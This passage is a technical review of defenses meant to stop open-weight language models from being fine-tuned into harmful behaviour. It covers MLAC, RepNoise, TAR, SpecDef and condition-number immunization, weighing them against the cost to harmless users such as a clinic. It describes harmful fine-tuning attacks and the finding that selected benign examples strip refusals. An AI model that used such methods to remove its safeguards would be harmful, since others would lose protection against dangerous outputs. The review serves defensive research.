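The defense slows fine-tuning, with an $R$ of 4, but the scores after eight passes alone would not show this. A clinic planning a single pass would gain 2 points instead of 7. It could train for three passes, but that takes four times as much computation as the undefended model needs, and repeated passes make the model more likely to memorize individual patients' records. A clinic that copied one of the five learning rates from a tutorial would also have a 45% chance of a failed run on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

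### Blocking one task while keeping another learnable

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test of this kind, using a very small text classifier, BERT-tiny. The data were professional biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. Identifying gender stood in for a harmful use, such as a government picking out members of a persecuted group, and identifying profession was the permitted task. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns, even a randomly initialized model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, so blocking the task would have meant little.

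Their method was MLAC, which Tamirisa and colleagues later adapted for comparison with TAR. In each update, it simulates $K$ steps of fine-tuning on the gender task, then adjusts the model's original weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{profession}}(\theta) - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}(\theta_1) + \dots + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}(\theta_K)}{K}$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ simulated steps. The model therefore gets better at identifying professions, and worse at identifying gender even after fine-tuning on it.

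After 50,000 such updates, the researchers attacked the model themselves. They ran 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze, and repeated the search six times with different samples of data. At every amount of data tested, the blocked model learned gender about as badly as one with random weights. Yet it learned profession better than the ordinary BERT-tiny when fine-tuned on a small number of examples.

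The profession result is weaker than it looks because MLAC had already trained the blocked model on that task. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this favors their method. They conclude only that a starting point exists from which a model can learn one task and not the other, and they leave it to future work to find one without using data from the permitted task. Open-weight developers face this harder problem because they can't include every user's task in the defense's training and won't have private data such as a Swiss hospital's patient records.

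Henderson and colleagues also defined a measure of speed, which they did not go on to use:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

$C$ is the computation needed to reach performance $p$ when the user can search over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of training procedures, and $\theta^r$ is a randomly initialized model. The formula gives the computation saved by starting from the released model instead of from scratch. The saving should be zero or less on a harmful task and as large as before on permitted tasks. The immunization paper cites this experiment as showing that learning takes a similar number of steps. This overstates the result, because Henderson and colleagues studied how much data the tasks needed and left computation for later work.

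Later defenses adopted the same goal. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) credits Henderson and colleagues with the idea, and *CTRAP* (2025) describes a mechanism that makes a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning but is meant to stay inactive during ordinary fine-tuning.

### Final scores on structured text

Representation Noising (RepNoise) trains a language model so that its hidden states on harmful text resemble random noise, while keeping its loss on harmless text low. To test whether a defended model could still learn permitted tasks, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with and without RepNoise on five datasets for generating structured text. They made one pass over each training set at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, then scored the models on separate test examples with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer, with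 1 being a perfect match.

| Dataset | Undefended, before | Undefended, after | RepNoise, before | RepNoise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| ConvWeather | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

This is the best of the final-score tests because both models start low and improve a lot. Their final scores never differ by more than 0.01. ViGGO is also the video-game dataset that the defended Llama model in the immunization demonstration could not learn, so a test on this task can detect a failure. The RepNoise model still resisted harmful training at the same learning rate. Training on 10,000 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score only to 0.12, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model.

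The equal final scores don't establish that the defended model learned as fast as the undefended one. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the result would satisfy the trainability condition if both were still improving at the end. But if the undefended model had levelled off early, the defended one could have taken several times as long to reach the same score. Learning curves would settle this. Testing a range of learning rates would also help, since Rosati and colleagues used three rates to test resistance but only one here.

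ROUGE-1 is also a lenient measure for clinical text because it ignores word order. A discharge note that swapped the doses of two drugs would get the same score as one with the correct doses.

Harmless training on one dataset, CACAPO, seems to have weakened the RepNoise defense. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the RepNoise model with 1,000 harmful examples at a lower learning rate, its harmfulness score reached 0.08. When they fine-tuned the model on CACAPO first, the same attack raised the score to 0.27. With each of the other four datasets, the score was 0.08 or lower.

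RepNoise's good result on Llama 2 may not carry over to other models. Rosati and colleagues found almost no capability loss on Llama 2, with MMLU accuracy falling from 46% to 45%. But when the *Token Buncher* researchers applied RepNoise with its default settings to Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy on the grade-school maths test GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 60.8% before any fine-tuning. Anyone fine-tuning that model on maths would first have to make up those 20 points. Better settings might have avoided some of the loss, as Rosati and colleagues warn that RepNoise is sensitive to them.

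### TAR and economics

To test whether TAR models could still learn, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on economics texts for two passes and measured their accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions on high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics. The biosecurity model's accuracy on these questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical security model's accuracy on the economics questions rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, while its accuracy on hazardous chemistry fell from 28.4% to 27.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR preserves benign fine-tunability.

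The TAR paper gives no results for an undefended model on this test, before or after the economics training, so readers can't tell whether five points is a normal gain. The gain may not be new learning, since the economics texts may have partly restored general knowledge that TAR had removed. An ordinary Llama 3 8B might score above 64.7% without any fine-tuning.

The learning rate also makes the test easier. The economics run used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, while TAR's biosecurity training taught the model to resist simulated attacks at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$, rates 10 and 20 times higher. A user who chose $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is not an unusual rate, might get a different result.

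The test is also limited by its use of multiple-choice questions. The models scored well above chance before training, so it doesn't show whether they can learn a task they initially do badly. Choosing among four answers is also much easier than writing a page of text, and a model can raise its score by recalling a few more facts or getting better at answering in the expected format. And economics is a long way from the biology that TAR suppresses. The test does show that TAR doesn't block all learning and that its safeguard can survive a gentle, harmless fine-tuning run, but it gives the clinic little reason to expect that a TAR model could learn to write medical notes.

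### Speed and instability on harder tasks

There is very little data on how quickly or reliably defended models learn harder tasks, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *Token Buncher* comes closest, and it is the only one of these studies to test harmless reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works only if the answers vary. The paper shows that the size of the training gradient is limited by the average entropy $\bar{H}$ of the model's output:

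$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le C \sqrt{\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)}$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $C$ is a constant. Token Buncher therefore trains the model to give almost the same response every time to a harmful request, leaving an attacker little to reinforce. It also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely words, so that further harmful training tends to produce gibberish.

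Low entropy on harmless questions would obstruct harmless reinforcement learning in the same way, so the method penalizes changes in the model's output distribution on a sample of 800 ordinary questions.

The researchers then trained defended and undefended versions of Qwen2.5 3B on two harmless tasks. For Countdown, in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, they trained on 5,000 worked solutions from a DeepSeek model. For GSM8K, they used reinforcement learning. They plotted accuracy throughout training and found no large gap between the two versions on either task. These curves are better evidence about learning speed than final scores, which would miss a model that lagged and then caught up. After subsequent harmful reinforcement learning, the defended model still gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of test prompts.

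However, the undefended model already scored 81.0% on GSM8K and the defended one 82.8%, so neither had much left to learn. The experiment covers a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the researchers don't count failed runs or compare learning rates. They also trained the defended model on 10,000 pairs of answers ranked by human preference and found that it still resisted attack afterwards, but they didn't report how well it had learned the preferences.

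*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests more models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its defense, BECON, had the best or second-best accuracy after harmless fine-tuning in every combination of model and dataset, which the paper describes as preserving trainability. But the experiment measures only harmfulness and final accuracy. It also simulates a commercial service in which the provider runs the fine-tuning, whereas the clinic would have to choose its own settings.

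PATCHER's poor maths scores with LoRA suggest that fine-tuning a defended model may be unstable or slow, but they don't measure stability or speed. It is hard to say how much the defense contributed to the poor scores without results for an undefended model trained both with and without LoRA, which would have taken only a few more runs.

There seem to be no published comparisons of how many fine-tuning steps defended and undefended models need to learn code or a new language. I expect problems to show up first on these tasks, because they probably require larger changes to the weights than a new output format does, and a defense that limits such changes would be more likely to interfere.

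 Learning to write clinical German would be a task of this kind for a model trained mostly on English.

Researchers measure training speed carefully when the training is harmful. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, for example, Rosati and colleagues report how many steps an attack takes, with a standard deviation over repeated runs. There is good evidence that some defended models can reach normal final scores on short, simple permitted tasks. But until someone measures speed as carefully for permitted tasks, there is hardly any evidence for the stronger claims that users will need no extra computation, that training will be as stable as usual across ordinary learning rates, or that a mechanism such as CTRAP's stays inactive throughout a long and difficult run.

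## Slowing all training by changing curvature

The defenses described so far all rely on training with chosen examples. In another approach, which needs no examples, the developer rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives the same outputs as before but later training becomes unstable or very slow. General capability hardly suffers, but every user loses the ability to fine-tune, including those with harmless tasks.

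### How curvature sets the number of steps

The gradient is only accurate at the current weights, and it changes as they move. Let $L$ be a bound on that change, so that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. One step of gradient descent then guarantees

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \rVert^2$$

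The guaranteed improvement is largest at $\eta = 1/L$ and disappears at $\eta = 2/L$. Beyond that point, a step along the most sharply curved direction can land farther from the minimum than it started, and training can diverge. Increasing the curvature tenfold therefore requires a learning rate about a tenth as large, which also cuts the guaranteed improvement per step to a tenth.

An example with only two directions shows how this affects a harmless user:

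$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_1 x^2 + y^2\right)$$

Let $y$ be the error on the clinic's task and $x$ the error in something unrelated, with zero the best value for both. The curvature is $L_1$ along $x$ and 1 along $y$. At a learning rate of $1/L_1$, one step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{1}{L_1} L_1 x_t = 0, \qquad y_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{L_1}\right) y_t$$

The error in $x$ disappears at once, but the error in $y$ shrinks by only a fraction $1/L_1$ per step. Cutting it a hundredfold takes

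$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1 - 1/L_1)}$$

steps, which is about 44 when $L_1 = 10$ and about 46,000 when $L_1 = 10{,}000$. The developer changed only the curvature along $x$. The clinic pays anyway because a single learning rate applies to both directions. If it kept the rate of 0.1 that worked when $L_1$ was 10, each step would now multiply $x$ by −999. The best fixed rate, $2/(L_1 + 1)$, only halves the wait, to about 23,000 steps.

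Real losses are more complicated, but Rosati and colleagues review results that support the same conclusion. The number of gradient descent steps needed to guarantee a small gradient on a smooth loss grows in proportion to $L$. For Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee on convex losses among methods that use only gradients, the number grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L}$, so raising the curvature 10,000-fold would still multiply it by 100.

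These results concern the worst case, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that a weak guarantee doesn't prove that training will be slow. In the example, if $x$ were the only error, one step would fix it no matter how large $L_1$ was. High curvature slows a user down when the task also requires movement along flatter directions. Almost any real task probably requires this, since a language model has billions of weights.

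### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues connect them to the curvature of the loss. Write $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and $\sigma_1$ for a matrix's largest singular value. They prove that, for suitable parts of a network,

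$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c\,\sigma_1(W)$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight matrices. The factor $c$ depends on the data, the rest of the network and how well the main directions of the matrices involved line up. Since $L$ is at least $\sigma_1(H)$, a developer can force $L$ up by enlarging $\sigma_1(W)$. If the directions line up badly, $c$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees very little, so the choice of matrix matters.

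SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of selected matrices by a factor $\alpha$. This would normally ruin the model's output, so SpecDef also adds layers that cancel the effect on the output.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how curvature can rise while the output stays the same. Suppose the output is $uv$ and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target. The curvature with respect to $u$ is $v^2$. When $u = v = 1$, the output and this curvature are both 1. Changing the weights to $u = 0.0001$ and $v = 10{,}000$ keeps the output at 1 but raises the curvature to 100 million.

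*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same effect for a product of two matrices. Multiplying one matrix by $a$ and dividing the other by $a$ leaves the product unchanged, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature grows at least as fast as $a^4$. In a test with 64-by-64 matrices and $a = 100$, ordinary gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled on a poor solution at the third. Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models, converged at all three rates but more slowly than without the scaling.

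Adam works better because it adjusts each weight's update to the usual size of that weight's gradient, but it can still fail if the scaling is extreme. Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step, so at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ it would change both the small weight $u = 0.0001$ and the output by 10%. With $u = v = 1$, the same step would change the output by about 0.002%.

### Benchmark scores stay, trainability goes

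Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly selected layers of a Llama 8B model. They tried multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and 1 billion and measured accuracy on MMLU, three other general benchmarks and the biosecurity questions. No score changed by more than 1 point, and the largest drop was 1.0 point on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, at a multiplier of 1 billion. By comparison, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points.

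They then trained the treated models with the AdamW optimizer at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the range in which the ordinary model learns. They counted a run as diverged if the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled, a sign that it had become much worse at predicting ordinary language. At a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore removed biosecurity knowledge diverged at every rate, usually by the first check at 10 steps. Training on harmful answers was harder to stop, with some runs surviving a multiplier of 10,000 at each rate except the highest. It took a multiplier of 1 million to make all of them diverge.

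The results were similar on a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, trained on harmful answers with LoRA. Without SpecDef, the model reached 60% harmful responses in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a SpecDef multiplier of 1,000, some runs at the two lower learning rates did not diverge. At 10,000, all runs diverged within 10 steps. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of this model takes under 15 seconds, so it also takes far less compute to apply than TAR.

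Training still failed at high multipliers, even with optimizers designed to handle curvature. Muon did best of the three tested, but all its runs diverged at a multiplier of 100,000. With Sophia, a multiplier of 1,000 was enough to make training diverge. However, too small a multiplier could speed up training instead of slowing it, because larger gradients can help as long as the steps don't overshoot.

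These experiments used harmful training, but the method doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless tasks, because it takes the model's weights as input and uses no harmful text. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that it prevents training on any kind of data. Starting close to the goal doesn't help. An ordinary Llama model that already answered 51% of the biosecurity questions correctly diverged in much the same way as one that had first unlearned the subject. A clinic that only wanted to change the format of its notes could therefore expect the same trouble as one teaching the model German.

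SpecDef meets the stability condition better than most defenses, since the model keeps its capabilities, but it fails the trainability condition almost completely.

The compensating layers also make the model larger. Treating every layer of SmolLM2, a small model, increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Treating only a few layers adds far fewer parameters. A compensating layer for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, so five would add about 1% to an 8-billion-parameter model. A hospital with two graphics cards could tolerate that increase, but probably not a model more than twice the original size.

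### Broken training and slow training

The two-direction example suggests that a user who keeps the normal learning rate will break the model, while one who lowers it enough to keep training stable will train more slowly. The Llama experiments demonstrate the breakage but provide less evidence about the slowdown, because the researchers tested only learning rates that work on an ordinary model.

The evidence that training takes longer comes from much smaller networks, including a two-layer transformer with layers only six units wide. Rosati and colleagues raised a singular value from 1 to 50, lowered the learning rate to match the measured curvature, and found that training took more steps. On a large model, a low enough learning rate might not work even if the user is willing to wait. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a small enough update leaves them unchanged.

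Sakamoto and colleagues, at Apple, measured the burden of slower training more directly, using a different kind of lock. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, with a stack of about 140 to 150 thin layers that computes nearly the same function. Training has to store or recompute intermediate results that running the model doesn't need to keep, so the extra layers disproportionately increase the memory or computation needed for training.

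The researchers fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3 0.6B on Wikipedia articles, at four learning rates. The locked model needed 4.8 times as much text to reach its best loss as the unlocked model needed to reach that same loss. Since both trained on the same amount of text per step, this corresponds to a slowdown ratio $R$ of about 4.8 at that target. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss, and at the highest learning rate it diverged while the unlocked model trained normally. After allowing for recomputation, the researchers estimated that the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation.

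This is an unusually clear measurement of how much a defense burdens people with harmless data, although it covers only one small model and one kind of text. DLR-Lock also lowers capability more than SpecDef does. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.8% on MMLU and from 55.9% to 50.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The researchers acknowledge that the burden also falls on users with harmless applications, but they see this as an advantage because attackers can't avoid it by choosing different data.

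### Earlier defenses under the same test

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defenses by trying to restore biosecurity knowledge at several learning rates. Each run lasted up to 510 steps and stopped early if the model reached 60% accuracy on held-out questions or diverged. The table gives the average number of steps to reach 60% for some of the models. ELM is an unlearning method, and the SpecDef model is an ELM model with a multiplier of 10,000.

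| Model | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

At the lowest learning rate, the models defended with RMU, RepNoise and TAR all appeared resistant. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the TAR model lasted 66 steps, just over three times as long as the undefended model. The models with the ten earlier defenses all relearned the material at some learning rate in the range. None of the nine built on Llama lasted more than 66 steps at the highest rate. A model whose developers had filtered its training data lasted 126 steps, but it was not based on Llama, so the results aren't directly comparable.

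The comparison is fair to SpecDef if the aim is to deny an attacker a working model, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. As a ranking, it would mislead people who want to adapt a model. The clinic would much prefer a defended model that relearns in 66 steps to one that breaks in 10, provided the first also learns discharge notes at a normal speed.

The earlier defenses don't seem to work by raising curvature. The singular values of the defended Llama models' weights closely matched those of the ordinary model, with none above about 15. This fits the evidence that a RepNoise model can still learn harmless tasks.

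Very high curvature may also be hard to produce by training. Sakamoto and colleagues used gradient descent on a small image classifier to look for weights that kept its outputs but greatly increased the curvature. None of their runs found such weights, although a simple calculation can construct them. Most defenses include a loss that protects ordinary performance, which probably also pushes training away from such weights. A developer is therefore unlikely to make a model untrainable in this way by accident.

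### Who would accept an untrainable model

Rosati and colleagues prove in the same paper that someone who knows about SpecDef can restore fast training, with overhead that grows linearly with model size. Under the paper's assumptions, this applies to any method that slows training through curvature. In their test on the 360-million-parameter model, with a multiplier of 10 million, restoring fast training raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A single ordinary graphics card can still handle that, though a large model would need more memory and time.

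The researchers conclude that controlling the speed of training can't provide security against a determined attacker. They say it might deter people with little skill or money but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. The clinic has less reason than an attacker to overcome the slowdown, and probably less expertise, so it would more likely choose another model. SpecDef could therefore exclude mainly harmless users when the attackers are determined.

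Rosati and colleagues see more promise in what they call the safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense. They suggest that the defense could stop users from accidentally removing safeguards, or stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in the rewards it trains on. This has some merit, because a clinic that fine-tunes an ordinary model may never notice that the safeguard has weakened, whereas one that tries to fine-tune a SpecDef model will see at once that something has gone wrong. But the safeguard survives only because the training fails, and that failure also prevents the model from learning anything useful from its rewards.

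An untrainable model would suit people who only want to run or inspect it. Sakamoto and colleagues note that open weights have benefits besides fine-tuning, such as auditing and the freedom to choose hardware and software. Aarau might have managed without fine-tuning, since putting example notes in the prompt worked almost as well. But Aarau would still have had trouble with SpecDef, because it ran 4-bit models and quantization destroys a SpecDef model's numerical stability.

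Some developers might also want an untrainable model for commercial reasons. A company could publish weights for others to run and audit while discouraging competitors from building on them. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presents the method as a lock on training for any downstream task and compares it to digital rights management, which restricts copying of films and music. The limit theorem seems less damaging in light of that comparison, because copy protection can be useful to a publisher without being unbreakable, particularly where the law forbids circumventing it.

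Developers who want others to build on their models would need the high curvature to affect only some kinds of training. Rosati and colleagues leave this to future work, but they suggest tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data. They also point to condition-number immunization, which tries to make the loss ill-conditioned only for harmful data.

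## Whether gradient descent can tell harmful from benign updates

A defense can selectively slow harmful training only to the extent that harmful and harmless examples produce different gradients. The clinic and an attacker may run the same program on the same downloaded weights, and the user's intent doesn't affect the gradients the program computes from a given set of examples. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, depends on a difference in gradients, and so do null-space methods, which try to keep updates out of certain directions.

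### The effect of one harmless step on a harmful task

Write $g_b$ for the gradient of the loss on benign data and $g_h$ for the gradient of the loss on harmful data, both at the current weights. One step of benign training moves the weights by $-\eta g_b$. If the step is small, the harmful loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta - \eta g_b) \approx \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_h$$

If the dot product is positive, the clinic's step also teaches the model a little of the harmful task. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on that task, and if it is negative, the step makes the model slightly worse at it. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used this estimate in *What is in Your Safe Data?* to look for harmless examples that weaken a model's safeguards.

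Suppose that $g_h = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so a step on the clinic's data lowers the harmful loss 60% as much as a step on harmful data would. Now suppose a defense blocks all movement along the first axis. The clinic's update shrinks from $-\eta(0.6, 0.8)$ to $-\eta(0, 0.8)$, and its own loss falls by

$$\eta\,(0.6, 0.8) \cdot (0, 0.8) = 0.64\,\eta$$

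instead of $\eta$. The clinic keeps 64% of its first-order progress. In general, if $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, blocking the harmful direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$. That is 99% when $c$ is 0.1 but only 19% when $c$ is 0.9. If the two datasets contain the same passage, that passage produces the same gradient in both, and blocking leaves nothing.

The overlap harms the clinic with or without a defense. When the dot product is positive, fine-tuning an undefended model erodes its safeguards, while a defense that blocks the harmful direction makes the model hard to fine-tune.

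*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a similar projection during training. When the user's gradient conflicts with the gradient of safety training, $g_{\text{align}}$, the method replaces it with

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}$$

This removes only the part of the update that would undo the safety training. However, whoever runs the fine-tuning has to agree to use it. The clinic might, but an attacker would not, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build any selectivity into the weights before release.

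### Making only the harmful task ill-conditioned

Condition-number immunization is meant to make gradient descent slower on a harmful task than on a permitted one. The condition number $\kappa$ of a loss is its largest curvature divided by its smallest, and a high value tends to slow gradient descent. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to raise $\kappa$ for a harmful task while lowering it for a permitted one.

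Their theory covers a simple setting. The developer releases a matrix $\theta$ that turns inputs into features. The user leaves $\theta$ fixed and trains only a linear model on top of it, using a squared loss. The Hessian is then

$$H = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

where $X$ contains the user's inputs. The developer can choose $\theta$ but not $K$.

For example, let $K$ be $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ for the harmful data and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ for the permitted data, so that $\kappa$ is 4 for both. If the developer chooses $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the harmful Hessian becomes $\mathrm{diag}(16, 1)$, with a $\kappa$ of 16, and the permitted one becomes $\mathrm{diag}(4, 4)$, with a $\kappa$ of 1. Under a standard bound, each step multiplies the squared error by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. The number of steps that guarantees a hundredfold reduction therefore rises from about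 16 to about 71 for the harmful task and falls to 1 for the permitted task.

This works because the two datasets vary most in different directions. If $K$ were $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ for both, every choice of $\theta$ would affect them equally. Zheng and colleagues make the more general point that when the main directions of the two datasets line up in the same order, no $\theta$ can slow one task and speed up the other. The user's target outputs do not appear in $K$, so in this setting two tasks with the same inputs have the same curvature, even if one is harmful and the other is not.

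In a test on house-price data, the "harmful" task was predicting sale prices and the permitted task was predicting lot sizes. Immunization raised the condition number for the harmful task about 19-fold and cut the one for the permitted task to about 5% of its original value. The effect was smaller on deep image classifiers, where the "harmful" task was recognizing car models. For a vision transformer, the condition number rose 7.9-fold for the harmful task and fell by about two thirds for the permitted task, while accuracy on the permitted task rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. For ResNet18, an older type of network, the condition number for the harmful task rose only 2.4-fold, and accuracy on the permitted task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%.

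Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the linear setting limits the theory. The theory also assumes that the developer has data for the permitted task, as in the BERT-tiny experiment by Henderson and colleagues, and that the user does not change the released features. These assumptions seem just as restrictive for open-weight language models. A clinic that fine-tunes a language model would break the second one, because it would change weights throughout the network.

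*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* extends the idea to language models. Its method, BECON, raises an estimate of the harmful condition number and also shrinks the harmful gradient itself, creating a plateau where harmful training makes little progress. This fits the dot-product argument. Since $g_b \cdot g_h = c\,\lVert g_b \rVert\, \lVert g_h \rVert$, a smaller harmful gradient also reduces the harm done by a benign step, without restricting how the clinic can change the weights.

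The plateau term reduced harmful answers more than the condition-number term did. After fine-tuning on maths data mixed with 20% harmful examples, a Llama 2 7B model with plain safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Adding only the condition-number term reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%.

BECON's training objective has no term for permitted tasks, so its selectivity must come from differences between harmful data and other data. The results on harmless fine-tuning were mixed. After fine-tuning, the immunized model was more accurate than a non-immunized model at classifying news stories (88.5% vs. 84.1%), about as accurate at judging sentiment, and less accurate on grade-school maths (16.0% vs. 18.2%).

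### Evidence that harmful answers have their own weights

A language model may separate harmful and harmless behavior more than their subject matter would suggest. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

They collected harmful answers from versions of each model whose refusals they had disabled. They then gave every weight $W$ a score,

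$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on those answers. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score identifies a weight that helps produce the harmful answers. The researchers also scored the weights on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and exempted those that mattered most. They set the remaining high-scoring weights to zero, a procedure called pruning. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion.

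Pruning reduced harmful answers even when the researchers had also disabled the model's refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it could cut harmfulness by 82% with a loss of no more than 5 points of accuracy on trivia questions, or by 97% with a loss of no more than 10. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Pruning those identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The sets of weights for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially with one another but hardly at all with the set for trivia questions. A defense built on one kind of harmful data might therefore cover others, which would help a developer meet the generalization condition.

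Safety training appears to create much of the separation. When the researchers let trivia scores fall by up to 5 points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the safety-trained Llama model but by only 48% in the model before instruction and safety training. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training, the separation that remained with refusals disabled appeared mainly after the model learned to prefer good answers over bad ones. Developers may therefore be able to increase separation through training. Separation was also clearer in larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none, while the versions with 14 and 32 billion showed the most.

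Finding separate weights doesn't show that the gradients are separate, though. Pruning tests which weights a fixed model needs, but fine-tuning can change any weight, including those that matter for harmful answers.

Another of the group's experiments comes closer to the question because it involves training. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues identified weights linked to this effect and pruned them from the original model before fine-tuning it. The model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less often on unrelated questions. Pruning can therefore separate at least some effects of a single training run, although in one Qwen model it also caused a significant drop in coding ability.

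### Harmless examples with harmful effects

Luxi He and colleagues found harmless examples that damage a model's safety as much as harmful ones do. They removed harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, two general datasets of instructions and answers, then selected the 100 remaining examples most similar to a few harmful ones. They measured similarity by either gradients or representations (the model's hidden states). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B Chat fully answered after training on each selection, compared with none before fine-tuning.

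| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Similar in representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Similar in gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, about the same as the worst selections of harmless examples. Many of the harmless examples selected were lists, bullet points or maths problems. Discharge notes usually list diagnoses and drugs, so they might well fall into the same group.

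Similarity to harmful gradients alone was a poor predictor of which benign examples would weaken refusal. When He and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by this similarity, fine-tuning on the 100 least similar led to a 53.1% success rate for harmful requests, compared with 46.6% for the 100 most similar. The ranking worked only when it also accounted for each example's distance from safe answers to the same harmful requests. The success rate was then 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100. A harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share a subject but differ in whether the model complies, so the overlap that weakens refusal may have more to do with answering directly than with any particular subject.

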